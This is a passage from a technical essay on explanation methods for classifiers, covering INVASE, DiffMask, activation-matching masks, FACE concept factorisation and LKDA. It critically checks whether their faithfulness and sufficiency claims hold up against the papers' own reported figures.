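where |S| is the number of features that the selector chose for x and λ is the price of each one.

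INVASE uses three networks. The baseline network takes the whole input and estimates p(Y|x). The predictor network, which is the evaluator, takes only the selected features and estimates p(Y|x_S). It also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is really zero. The selector network gives each feature a probability, and each feature is kept independently at random with that probability. For a training example with label y, the loss of a selection S is the predictor's negative log-probability of y minus the baseline's, plus λ|S|.

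Suppose the baseline gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. The predictor gives it 0.60 from three features and 0.85 from five. The differences in surprise are 0.405 and 0.057 nats. At λ = 0.1 the total losses are 0.705 and 0.557, so the five-feature selection is better. At λ = 0.2 they are 1.005 and 1.057, so the three-feature selection is better.

The random draws have no gradient, so INVASE uses a technique from reinforcement learning. It samples a selection, computes its loss, and lowers the selector's probability of choosing it again in proportion to that loss. Selections with low loss therefore become more likely relative to those with high loss. Subtracting the baseline's surprise makes this less noisy, because some labels are surprising whatever the selector shows, and the selector shouldn't be penalised for them.

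Yoon notes that Y can come from a dataset or a model, but INVASE as he presents it trains all three networks on real labels, so the selected features are those that predict the outcome. To explain a particular model, the user has to train INVASE on that model's outputs instead.

Yoon tested the method on artificial data with 11 independent features, using 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. In the three harder datasets, the sign of the eleventh feature determines which of two formulas produces the label. The table gives the percentage of relevant features that each method found and the percentage of its selected features that were irrelevant.

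| Dataset | INVASE: found | INVASE: irrelevant | L2X: found | L2X: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 99.8 | 10.3 | 79.5 | 21.8 |
| Syn5 | 84.8 | 1.1 | 74.8 | 26.3 |
| Syn6 | 90.1 | 7.4 | 83.3 | 16.7 |

Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. In Syn4, half the inputs have three relevant features and the other half have five, but L2X had to choose four every time. Even a perfect selector of four would find only 90 per cent of the relevant features on average, and 12.5 per cent of its choices would be irrelevant. Still, L2X fell well short of that, and INVASE was designed specifically to vary the number of features it selects for each input.

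The INVASE figures also look fragile. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) ran both methods on data generated by the same formulas as Syn4. L2X found 78.5 per cent of the relevant features, almost the same as before, but INVASE found only 80.6 per cent. Most of its misses were of the eleventh feature, which determines which formula applies.

### DiffMask: a cap on the divergence

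Both methods leave the user to guess a number, either k or λ, without knowing how much divergence will result. De Cao and colleagues turn the problem round in their method, DiffMask. The user states how much divergence is tolerable, and training looks for the smallest selection that stays within it:

minimise the number of inputs kept, subject to D(p‖q) ≤ m for every x.

D is a divergence between the two outputs. If D is KL, Pinsker's inequality turns the cap m on D into a limit on how much any class's probability can change, which is easier to reason about than a penalty per word.

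Gradient descent can't enforce such a constraint directly, so De Cao and colleagues add λ(D − m) to the number of words kept. Training adjusts the mask to lower this total and adjusts λ to raise it. λ grows while the divergence D is above the cap m, which gives the divergence more weight, and shrinks once D is below m, which lets the mask drop more words. Their formula uses one λ for the entire dataset, so it controls the average divergence, and a single input can exceed the cap if others stay under it.

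DiffMask uses the original model to evaluate explanations. It replaces each dropped word with a learned vector, the same for every position and input, and runs the model again. De Cao and colleagues prefer this to a vector of zeros, which may be a meaningful input to the model. DiffMask samples its masks from a probability distribution that sometimes gives mask values of exactly zero, so words can be removed completely during training rather than only partly.

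DiffMask differs from the earlier methods mainly in its selector's input. Small classifiers read the model's own hidden states at each layer, and DiffMask drops a word if the classifier at any layer up to a chosen depth marks it for removal. This design is meant to avoid what De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias, the mistake of concluding that the model didn't use a word because removing it leaves the output unchanged.

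The problem appears in a small network that reads a list of digits and decides whether it contains more of one given digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. The network is right more than 99 per cent of the time. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient input always returns a single digit, since a list consisting of one 8 contains more 8s than 1s. This explanation is sufficient and as short as possible, but it is wrong about how the network works, because the network could not be so accurate without counting.

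DiffMask gives a better answer than exhaustive search. It keeps every digit at the first layer, where the network has not yet combined the digits with the question, and only the 8s and 1s one layer later. De Cao and colleagues could check this because the network's hidden states separate the digits named in the question from all others, which suggests that the first part of the network filters and the second part counts. They normalised each method's attributions to hidden states into a distribution and compared it with the correct one, which spreads the credit evenly over the digits named in the question. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.00 for DiffMask, 0.27 for exhaustive search, and between 0.18 and 0.27 for three other attribution methods.

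Exhaustive search solves the sufficiency problem exactly but performs badly, while DiffMask performs well because of a restriction on the selector that has nothing to do with matching outputs. This is some of the best evidence for the method, but it also limits the general argument. Without that restriction, and with each sentence optimised separately, DiffMask only roughly approximates exhaustive search. On a sentiment classifier, this version found the exact optimum for 33 per cent of sentences, against 9 per cent for a reinforcement-learning alternative.

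### Activation matching for images

Recent work has added more terms to the loss. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network to produce a mask for one image at a time. They multiply the mask by the image, which blacks out the unwanted pixels, and run the fixed classifier on both versions. The loss has seven terms, each of which rules out a particular kind of bad mask:

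| Term | What it penalises | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Differences in internal activations at several layers | The same output by a different internal route |
| KL divergence | KL(p‖q) over all classes | The right label with distorted probabilities elsewhere |
| Cross-entropy | −ln q(y) for the model's top class y | Similar activations but a different label |
| Area | The total size of the mask | Keeping more of the image than the prediction needs |
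| Binarisation | The sum of m − m² over mask values m | Half-visible pixels |
| Total variation | Differences between neighbouring mask values | Scattered specks |
| Robustness | −ln q(y) after random noise replaces the hidden pixels | Reliance on the background |

The binarisation term is zero when a mask value is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when the value is 0.5. If training uses only the activation-matching losses, the mask keeps almost the entire image, as expected from a sufficiency loss with no limit on the explanation's size. If training omits only the area term, the mask grows to cover the whole object.

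The masks can be very small. In a photograph of an Entlebucher, a breed of dog, about 5 per cent of the pixels were enough for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to predict the same label. For an otter it was about 2 per cent, mostly face and fur. In a picture with several otters, the method produced separate masks for different animals, so an image can have more than one sufficient explanation. The masks for errors are perhaps the most useful. When the classifier mislabelled a wooden toilet seat as a paintbrush, the mask highlighted the decorative print on the seat.

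The same researchers tried the method on five standard image architectures in *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) and used the masks to trace which internal channels contribute to a prediction. They say the explanations are guaranteed to replicate the model's behaviour, but the confidences they report do not fit this claim. The last column below gives the smallest forward KL compatible with each pair of confidences, found by merging all the other classes into one.

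| Model's label | Confidence, full image | Confidence, explanation | Forward KL at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Aircraft carrier | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Entlebucher | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Granny Smith apple | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Window shade | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Radio (really a charger) | 0.28 | 0.91 | 1.17 |

Suhail and colleagues count the higher confidence as a success and attribute it to the removal of irrelevant background. But the model gave only a 28 per cent probability that the charger was a radio, so an explanation that raises this to 91 per cent has left out whatever kept it low. Most of these explanations fail if they are meant to reproduce the whole distribution.

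The weights in the loss probably contribute to this. KL is lowest when q equals p, while the cross-entropy term is lowest when the label has a probability of 1. In the settings that EXP-CAM reports, the weight on cross-entropy is between 3 and 16 times the weight on KL. For the apple, the weights were 10 for cross-entropy and 0.64 for KL, so the two terms together are lowest when the label's probability is about 0.95, although the model gave it 0.10. Dropping the cross-entropy term, or keeping it small, would bring the method closer to its stated aim.

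The evidence is also thin. Both papers present individual images, without averages over a test set, and the weights change between images. In the comparisons on photographs, the area weight ranges from 5.3 to 56 or more. Someone who can retune a method for each image can usually make its mask look tidier than the output of a rival method with no such settings.

### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

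A more basic difficulty is that an explanation alone can be unlike anything in a fixed model's training data. A classifier trained on whole photographs, for example, has not been trained on photographs with 95 per cent of the pixels blacked out. Jethani and colleagues object that using the model on such inputs breaks a central assumption of machine learning, that a model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on. The model will still return probabilities, but they may depend on the blacked-out area as much as on the visible pixels.

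A good selection can score badly because the gaps confuse the model. It is worse when a bad selection scores well, because training favors masks with good scores. A free-form mask over thousands of pixels introduces its own edges and shapes, and some of them may happen to push the classifier towards the right label. The rise in confidence for the Entlebucher could come from the missing background, the cross-entropy term or these accidental effects of the mask, and one image isn't enough to tell which.

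This objection applies fully to DiffMask and activation matching because both use the original model as their evaluator. Their precautions help only in part. The random noise in activation matching ensures that a mask doesn't depend on the surroundings being black, but a dog's face surrounded by static is no more like the classifier's training images than one surrounded by black. DiffMask learns whatever vector keeps the loss low, and that vector needn't resemble any word.

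A more principled reply is infilling, which runs the model on several realistic completions of the visible features to approximate the average that Covert and colleagues argue for. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) treats the filler as a probability distribution that the designer chooses, with the zeros in L2X as one special case. If the filler were perfect, the model would receive only natural inputs, and the average would equal the p(Y|X_S) in the mutual-information identity. Infilling requires a good generative model and many runs of the classifier for every mask. An imperfect filler also adds its own errors to q. If it always completes an ear as a dog, the ear will look sufficient for "dog" even if the data contain many cats with similar ears.

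The other reply is to train a surrogate, a separate evaluator that learns from masked inputs and so finds them familiar. L2X already has one, although its accuracy test goes back to the original classifier and zeros. Jethani and colleagues train theirs on random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half, whatever the input. They prove that with unlimited data and capacity such a network learns the correct prediction for every subset. Their selection method, REAL-X, then trains a selector against this evaluator, which learns nothing from the selector's own choices. (In L2X the two train together, and on MNIST it classified digits with 96 per cent accuracy from one selected pixel, so the selector was evidently signalling the answer.)

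On MNIST, the evaluator inside REAL-X reached 93.8 per cent accuracy from the selected pixels, against 97.8 per cent for a network that saw the full images. A second evaluator, which Jethani and colleagues trained on random masks purely for testing, reached 86.7 per cent. These figures are evidence about sufficiency. Two radiologists also ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This ranking shows that the selections make medical sense, which is again a matter of plausibility.

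Random masks don't expose the surrogate to every kind of selection, however. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random mask keeps about 392 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A selection of 40 pixels is 25 standard deviations below that average, so the surrogate will never have been trained on one. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal may be hard to reach in practice, and report that their evaluator performed similarly to separate models trained for each subset. Varying the proportion of visible features during training would be a simple way to include small selections too.

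Both replies also change what the loss measures. Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's income in pounds, and the data also contain the same income in euros. If hidden features are set to zero, the euro figure alone is useless because the model ignores it. With infilling or a surrogate, the euro figure is sufficient because it determines the income in pounds and hence the model's prediction, so the KL divergence is zero for a feature the model never uses. Setting features to zero tests what the model does with an unnatural input, while infilling and surrogates test whether the selected features contain enough information to predict what it does with a natural one. The mutual-information identity supports only the second interpretation, so the best argument for fitting explanations to a fixed model is about information and does not show which features the model uses.

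## Concepts fitted to a classifier's predictions: the FACE method

A concept-based explanation hides no pixels, so it avoids some of the problems of masks. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues make the most explicit claim for this approach in *FACE*, which extracts concepts from a fixed image classifier and adds a KL term so that the concepts reproduce the classifier's predictions. They write in their conference slides that *FACE* "guarantees faithfulness of output explanations". The guarantee is narrower than this wording suggests, and the paper's tables raise doubts about whether the KL term produced the reported gains.

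### Factorising the activations

FACE splits the classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into activations, and a head, which turns the activations into class scores. In ResNet-34 the encoder's output has 512 channels, none of them ever negative, and the head is a single linear layer. To explain one class, FACE proceeds as follows:

1. It collects at least 1,000 images that the classifier correctly assigns to the class.
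2. It cuts crops of 64 by 64 pixels from the images, runs them through the encoder and averages each channel over the crop.
3. It stacks the results in a matrix A, with one row per crop and one column per channel.
4. It looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that A ≈ UWᵀ. Each of the 25 columns of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop.

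Step 4 is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), in which concepts can add together but not cancel out. This tends to produce recognisable parts such as ears or fur. Two earlier methods, ICE and CRAFT, also use NMF, but they minimise only the reconstruction error ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², which is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and UWᵀ.

A low reconstruction error can still change the prediction, because the head may depend heavily on a channel that varies little. Suppose a two-class classifier has two channels, a₁ and a₂, and its head gives the first class a lead of 6a₂ − 1.5 in logits. For the activations (10, 0.5) the lead is 1.5, so the first class has a probability of 0.82. Here are two possible reconstructions:

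| Reconstruction | Reconstruction error | Probability of first class | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| (9, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0 |

Ordinary NMF prefers the first, which reverses the prediction. FACE therefore minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(h(A)‖h(UWᵀ)),

where h stands for the head followed by a softmax. In the example, the second reconstruction wins once λ exceeds about 0.39. At λ = 10⁻⁵ the KL term adds only 0.00001 to the first row's loss, so the first still wins.

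The network stays frozen, and training changes only U and W. The usual NMF update rules don't work with the extra term, so FACE uses gradient descent and resets any negative entry to zero after each step.

With a linear head, the scores can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the activations. Bhusal and colleagues' claim in their slides that nothing bounds the change in the prediction without the KL term is therefore too strong for this case. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, and their method preserves the classifier's labels without an output term. The multiple can be large, though, so the bound may be too loose to be useful.

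### What Pinsker's inequality guarantees

The guarantee in *FACE* is Pinsker's inequality. For the L1 gap, which is twice the total variation, it reads

‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2·KL(p‖q)).

To prove it, merge the classes into two groups, those where p(y) ≥ q(y) and the rest. Let P and Q be the probabilities that p and q give to the first group. Merging leaves the L1 gap at 2(P − Q) and cannot increase the KL divergence, so it is enough to prove the two-class case. Hold P fixed and define

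g(Q) = P ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) ln[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)] − 2(P − Q)².

The derivative of g is −(P − Q)[1/(Q(1 − Q)) − 4]. Since Q(1 − Q) is at most ¼, the derivative is never positive while Q is below P. So g never increases as Q rises towards P, and since g(P) = 0, g is never negative over that range. The KL divergence is therefore at least 2(P − Q)², which is half the square of the L1 gap.

Bhusal and colleagues measured both sides of the inequality on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The lowest mean KL was 0.302, which gives a bound of √(2 × 0.302) = 0.777 on the L1 gap. The measured gap averaged 0.532, out of a possible 2.

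The top class can change only if its lead over the runner-up disappears, and the lead can't change by more than the L1 gap. A bound of 0.777 therefore guarantees that the top class stays the same only where its lead exceeds 0.777, as with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. For less certain predictions, a KL of this size doesn't rule out a change. If p = (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and q = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the divergence is only 0.218, but the first class's lead falls from 0.60 to zero.

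The figure of 0.302 is also an average. If nine images in ten had a KL of zero and the tenth had a KL of 3.02, the bound would still hold for the average gap, but not for the tenth image. The bound also doesn't carry over to new images, because FACE sets no limit on KL in advance and only measures it on the images it has. On those images, one can measure the gap directly. In practice, FACE did better than the bound guarantees. Its reconstructions kept the correct label every time on the ImageNet and COCO classes tested with ResNet-34.

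Bhusal and colleagues also argue that a small KL makes the prediction respond almost linearly to changes in the concepts. Pinsker's inequality doesn't show this, because it compares two predictions at one point, and two functions can agree at a point while having different slopes there. With a linear head, the logits are already linear in U whatever the value of λ.

A more basic limit is that the outputs depend on U and W only through their product. Suppose two crops have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). One exact factorisation uses the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), with some of both in each crop. Another uses the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2), with only one in each crop. Both reproduce the classifier's outputs with zero reconstruction error and zero KL, so the loss can't be used to determine which set of concepts better explains why the classifier produces those outputs.

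### The reported results

The experiments cover ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and four attributes from CelebA (photographs of celebrities). FACE ranks the concepts by how much of the variation in the output each accounts for when their amounts vary at random. The deletion score is the average fall in accuracy as the top-ranked concepts go to zero one after another. The insertion score is the average accuracy as they return in the same order, starting from none. Higher is better for both. These are the results for ResNet-34, averaged over five runs:

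| Data | KL: CRAFT | KL: FACE | Insertion: CRAFT | Insertion: FACE | Deletion: CRAFT | Deletion: FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.932 | 0.969 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.861 | 0.971 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

With 25 concepts, the deletion score can't exceed 25/26, or 0.96. FACE's ImageNet score of 0.891 would result if accuracy stayed at 100 per cent through about two deletions and then fell to zero, while CRAFT's would result if the drop came after about five. FACE also did better on a second network, MobileNetV2, where its ImageNet deletion score was 0.882, compared with 0.646 for CRAFT.

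Some of FACE's concepts look odd. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlights hair and FACE highlights the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on facial features. They rightly note that a classifier needn't use the cues people expect, but a poor explanation could also highlight the face. They acknowledge that they ran no study with human users.

### Where the gains come from

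Bhusal and colleagues varied λ over 45 orders of magnitude on ImageNet. These are some of the values they report for ResNet-34:

| λ | Mean KL(p‖q) | Mean L1 gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 | 0.532 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 0.769 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 | 1.545 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.258 | 1.364 |

A λ of 10⁻²⁵ is effectively zero, and the results at 10⁻⁵ match those at 10⁻²⁵ to three decimals. Yet *FACE* gives 10⁻⁵ as the value for ImageNet in its experiment on the number of concepts. For the main results, it states only that λ was the best value for each dataset. A rough calculation shows why such a small weight would do nothing. The mean squared error is about 0.5 per entry, so with 512 channels the reconstruction term is about 127 per crop, while the KL term at λ = 10⁻⁵ is about 0.000003.

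Larger weights make the KL worse, which shouldn't happen if training finds the minimum. Let R and K be the reconstruction error and the KL at the minimum, for a small weight a and a larger weight b. Each solution is the best for its own weight, so

R_a + aK_a ≤ R_b + aK_b and R_b + bK_b ≤ R_a + bK_a.

Adding the two gives (b − a)K_b ≤ (b − a)K_a, so the KL can't rise with the weight. Since it does rise in the table, either the optimiser stopped far from the minimum or the table measures KL on data other than the training crops. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching 1,000 class probabilities is difficult for the optimiser. If so, FACE fails to minimise its own loss when the KL term is strong.

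The two sets of ImageNet results are also inconsistent. The main results give a KL of 0.220, but the lowest KL in the λ sweep is 0.302, although both use ResNet-34, 25 concepts and 10,000 images. The paper does not explain the difference. If 0.302 is the right figure, FACE matches the classifier's predictions less closely than CRAFT, which has a KL of 0.240.

The starting point may explain more of the gain than the KL term. FACE starts U and W from a singular value decomposition of the activations, adapted to avoid negative entries. For the single class "golf", Bhusal and colleagues compared this with a random start:

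| Start | KL | Insertion | Deletion | Concentration of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.49 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Changing only the starting point moved the deletion score by 0.53, almost four times FACE's lead over CRAFT on ImageNet. Part of this comes from poor optimisation, because the random start also ended with a much higher reconstruction error. The Gini index in the last column suggests another reason. Its maximum with 25 concepts is 0.96, so a value of 0.95 means one concept holds more than four fifths of the total importance. For non-negative data, the leading component of a singular value decomposition is usually close to the average. If FACE's first concept stays near its starting point, it may be little more than the average golf activation. Deleting it would destroy the prediction and inserting it would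 restore the prediction, so both scores would be high even without a KL term.

This is an inference from the tables, and Bhusal and colleagues interpret their results differently. They report that a small penalty, such as λ = 10⁻⁵, significantly improves both insertion and deletion on ImageNet and COCO. It is hard to see how it could, because the predictions are the same as at λ = 10⁻²⁵ and the KL term affects the concepts only through those predictions. A run with λ = 0 and the same starting point, optimiser and stopping rule would show whether the penalty causes the improvement.

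Their comparison of losses on ImageNet is the best evidence on the other side, since changing the loss did change the results:

| Extra term | Insertion | Deletion | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.220 |
| Reverse KL | 0.959 | 0.875 | 0.279 |
| Squared logit error | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.315 |

At least one of these terms must have been strong enough to affect the results. But the table doesn't list the weights, and in the sweep a stronger term made the KL worse. Forward KL may have ranked first because it interfered least with the reconstruction, since its gradients with respect to the logits are bounded and those of the other two are not. All three versions also beat CRAFT on deletion, which suggests that something they share, such as the starting point, contributed.

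The CelebA results also cast doubt on whether closer agreement of outputs explains the better deletion score. *FACE* uses a λ of 10⁵ there in its experiment on the number of concepts, so the KL term probably does have an effect, and FACE's KL is about a fifth of CRAFT's. Yet the deletion score improves by only 0.031, less than the standard deviation of CRAFT's runs. On ImageNet, where the two methods have almost the same KL, it improves by 0.139. If agreement of outputs explained the improvement, one would expect a larger gain on CelebA than on ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the small gain on CelebA to its having only four classes.

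The closest work to a replication is by Akash and colleagues, though Bhusal co-wrote both papers. They tested FACE on 500 ImageNet classes alongside their own method, LAD. In LAD, a language model proposes 25 named concepts for a class, and an image-text model, CLIP, scores how strongly each concept appears at each position in an image. LAD fixes these scores as U, learns only W and has no output term.

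| Method | Term for matching outputs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | yes | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | no | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| CRAFT | no | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | no | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| Plain NMF | no | 0.942 | 0.507 |

FACE's advantage over CRAFT and ICE therefore holds for many more classes. Akash and colleagues credit its high deletion score to training against the classifier's outputs, but LAD scores nearly as high without such training. The plain NMF in the last row factorises the activations at separate image positions instead of averages over crops, so it isn't equivalent to FACE with λ = 0. On photographs of the retina, FACE's lead over CRAFT on deletion was smaller (0.863 against 0.850), and LAD scored higher than both, at 0.954. Akash and colleagues also found that FACE's leading concept for electric guitars highlighted a different region in each image they show,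 as one might expect if the concept were an average of the whole class.

### Scores that resemble the training loss

A good score on the quantity a method was trained to optimise shows that training worked, but it is weak evidence of anything else. It is also unfair to compare that score with the scores of methods trained on something different. FACE's lower KL is the clearest example, because FACE minimises KL during training and CRAFT and ICE do not.

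The insertion and deletion scores aren't fully independent of the training loss, because both use the head's accuracy on reconstructed activations, and the loss trains reconstructions to preserve the model's predictions. The deletion score can't exceed the accuracy before any deletion. For the COCO class "train", CRAFT's reconstructions kept the right label only 40 per cent of the time, so its deletion score for that class could be at most 0.38, even with a perfect ranking of its concepts. One such class lowers the highest possible five-class average by 0.12, more than half of FACE's lead on COCO. The effect is probably small on ImageNet, where Akash and colleagues found that CRAFT's reconstructions kept 97.6 per cent of the labels.

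Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, devised a check for such scores. They started with a perfect explanation made from the weights of the classifier's final layer, then replaced each concept's importance with a random number, and finally made the concepts random too. A good score should get worse at each step. ICE's score rebuilds the activations, runs the head and counts matching labels, much like FACE's KL term. It stayed at 100 per cent when only the importances were random and fell to 3.3 per cent when the concepts were random as well. FACE's KL term would also fail to detect random importances, because it doesn't use the importances that users see.

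Kumar and Ahuja propose a simpler test, called SURF, which multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance, adds up the results and compares the total with the classifier's output for every class. On a 101-class dataset, with five concepts per class, ICE preserved the classifier's top label in 98.9 per cent of cases, but its probabilities differed from the classifier's by a total variation of 0.63. The figures for CRAFT were 90.6 per cent and 0.88. Kumar and Ahuja did not test FACE. SURF is stricter than the earlier scores, though a method could also be trained on it.

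Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion scores. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the resulting activations can be as far from the head's training data as a masked photograph is from a whole classifier's. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) adds that the intervention and the explanation share parameters in earlier concept methods. In FACE, the W that defines the concepts also rebuilds the activations after each deletion. A more independent test would edit the image, for example by removing a rabbit's ears, and check whether the prediction changes as the concepts imply.

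### The choice of test inputs

Matching outputs can mean quite different things depending on which inputs and which outputs have to match. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, distinguish three grades for explanations that use named concepts:

| Grade | Inputs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Most faithful | all possible images | all outputs |
| Somewhat faithful | a chosen set of images | all outputs |
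| Least faithful | a chosen set of images | the top class only |

The first two grades differ only in the inputs, but Ramaswamy and colleagues call the first intractable and train only for the other two. They explained a scene classifier using about 20,000 labelled images, keeping a fifth for testing. The classifier distinguishes 365 scene types, but they explained only the 20 most common in those images. With continuous concept scores, the average distance from the model's outputs was 2.20 for explanations trained on all outputs and 23.80 for those trained on the top class. Some of this gap again comes from scoring a method by its training loss, since the explanations trained on all outputs used squared error in training and the others didn't.

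The concepts changed even more. Ramaswamy and colleagues built six versions of each explanation by combining the two lower grades with three ways of encoding the concepts. For the typical scene type, any two versions shared only one of their ten most important concepts. With true concept labels as input, when the explanation had to match all outputs, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow. When it had to match only the top class, they were cap, buffet and saucepan.

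FACE belongs to the second grade, but it uses an unusually narrow set of images, those of one class that the classifier already gets right. Agreement with the classifier is easy to achieve on these images. Suppose the classifier gives "golf" a probability of 0.98 for half of its golf images and 0.92 for the rest. An explanation that returned 0.95 for every image would have an average KL of 0.01 nats, yet it would be useless on images of churches. Kumar and Ahuja give a similar reason for the poor results of most methods they tested, which is that concepts learned from one class reconstruct images of other classes badly. Testing FACE's golf concepts on churches, and on golf images that the classifier gets wrong, would show whether they capture what separates golf from other classes or only what golf images have in common.

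## The case for training the model to agree with its explanation

A fixed model may have no faithful explanation that people can read. Suppose a question-answering system combines a language model with a knowledge graph and shows users a path through the graph as the reason for each answer. If the language model determines almost every answer by itself, no path through the graph can be faithful, however carefully it is chosen. Some researchers therefore retrain such models so that their predictions depend on the part that people read.

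Training a model to agree with its explanation can be worthwhile for anyone building a new system. If two models are equally accurate and users can inspect what one of them relies on, the builder loses nothing by deploying that one. The case therefore depends on whether retraining reduces accuracy and whether the retrained model actually relies on what its explanation shows.

### LKDA: making a knowledge graph carry the answer

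Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, propose a training method for such hybrids called LKDA (LM-KG Distribution-aware Alignment). The figures below come from their revision of September 2024. The task is multiple choice, with five answers per question in the CommonsenseQA dataset and four in OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. Training works like this:

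1. A language model, RoBERTa-Large, reads the question together with one candidate answer and turns them into a vector.
2. A graph encoder reads a subgraph of ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts. It passes information between linked concepts, and attention weights set how much each link contributes.
3. Fusion layers combine the two and give the candidate a score. A softmax over the candidates' scores gives p.
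4. LKDA removes the text encoder's contribution from the fusion layers and scores the candidates again, which gives q.
5. The loss is the cross-entropy for the correct answer plus λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q. Its gradient updates every parameter.

The links with the highest attention then form the explanation. Zhai and Zubiaga argue that in ordinary hybrids this attention explains little. They cite earlier work in which counting the kinds of links in the subgraph did about as well as an elaborate graph encoder. When they detached the text encoder from GreaseLM, one of the three hybrids they tested, accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set fell by 39.7 points, to about 38 per cent.

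In the table, agreement is the percentage of questions on which the full model and the text-detached model choose the same answer. Each cell gives the figure before and after LKDA.

| Hybrid | Agreement, CommonsenseQA dev | Agreement, OpenBookQA test | Accuracy, OpenBookQA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 43.5 → 98.5 | 45.5 → 98.0 | 70.4 → 80.0 |
| GreaseLM | 41.2 → 98.9 | 62.7 → 99.6 | 71.6 → 82.4 |
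| MHGRN | 52.3 → 95.5 | 73.0 → 97.4 | 67.4 → 66.6 |

Accuracy on the CommonsenseQA test set barely changed, with gains of at most 0.1 points. On OpenBookQA, two hybrids gained about ten points and MHGRN lost 0.8 points, about four of the 500 test questions. The large gains may be a side effect of regularisation. OpenBookQA has half as many questions as CommonsenseQA, and having to answer without the text encoder may keep a model from overfitting to the smaller dataset.

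The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because the Jensen–Shannon term trains p and q to match, which is nearly what agreement measures. The paper also gives two different figures for QA-GNN's agreement on the CommonsenseQA test set before LKDA, 75.7 per cent in the text and 39.8 in the table. The table is probably right, since the paper twice reports a gain of 58.9 points to reach 98.7.

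It is less clear what information the text-detached model still receives. After LKDA, GreaseLM is right on 77.8 per cent of the CommonsenseQA development set and agrees with its text-detached version on 98.9 per cent of questions. The detached version must therefore be right at least 76.7 per cent of the time, twice as often as before LKDA. Zhai and Zubiaga leave the node features in place when they detach the text encoder, and their appendix describes input node features that RoBERTa-Large computes from the question and answer together. If the features are computed this way, the wording of the question can still reach the prediction through the nodes. High attention on a link might then reflect that wording rather than the fact the link records. A run with node features computed from the concept names alone would show whether the detached model depends on the wording.

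The node-removal test is better evidence than agreement. Zhai and Zubiaga removed node features, starting with the nodes that had the highest attention, and measured accuracy. Removing a tenth barely affected the original QA-GNN but lowered the LKDA version's accuracy by around 10 per cent, so the retrained model depends on its graph. Agreement can't show this, because a model with two redundant sources of information gives the same answer when either one is missing.

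The test is weaker evidence about the attention weights. Removing random nodes also hurt the LKDA models more than node removal hurt the originals, so much of the steeper fall comes from greater dependence on the graph as a whole. The relevant comparison for attention is between random and targeted removal in the same model, and targeted removal lowered accuracy faster at every level. How much faster may depend on the set-up, since *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that such tests are sensitive to how much they remove at a time and what replaces it.

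### Saliency guided training

LKDA needs a model with a separate part to read. Saliency guided training, the method of Ismail and colleagues, works on any classifier with gradients. A saliency map is an attribution map that usually comes from the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature. These maps are often noisy, and the method trains the classifier to have cleaner ones. For each batch:

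1. It computes the gradient of the output for every feature and sorts the features.
2. It masks the k lowest. In images and time series, random values from the feature's range replace them. In text, the preceding high-gradient word replaces each low-gradient word, so the sentence keeps its length.
3. It runs the classifier on both versions and minimises the classification loss plus λ·KL(p‖q), with λ = 1 in all the experiments.

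(As written, the formula sorts signed gradients, so it would mask strongly negative features first, although Ismail and colleagues treat these as informative.)

A two-class linear model shows what the KL term does. Let feature j have weight w_j in the logit, and let masking change its value by δ. The logit changes by w_j·δ, and for small changes

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ p(1 − p) w_j² δ²,

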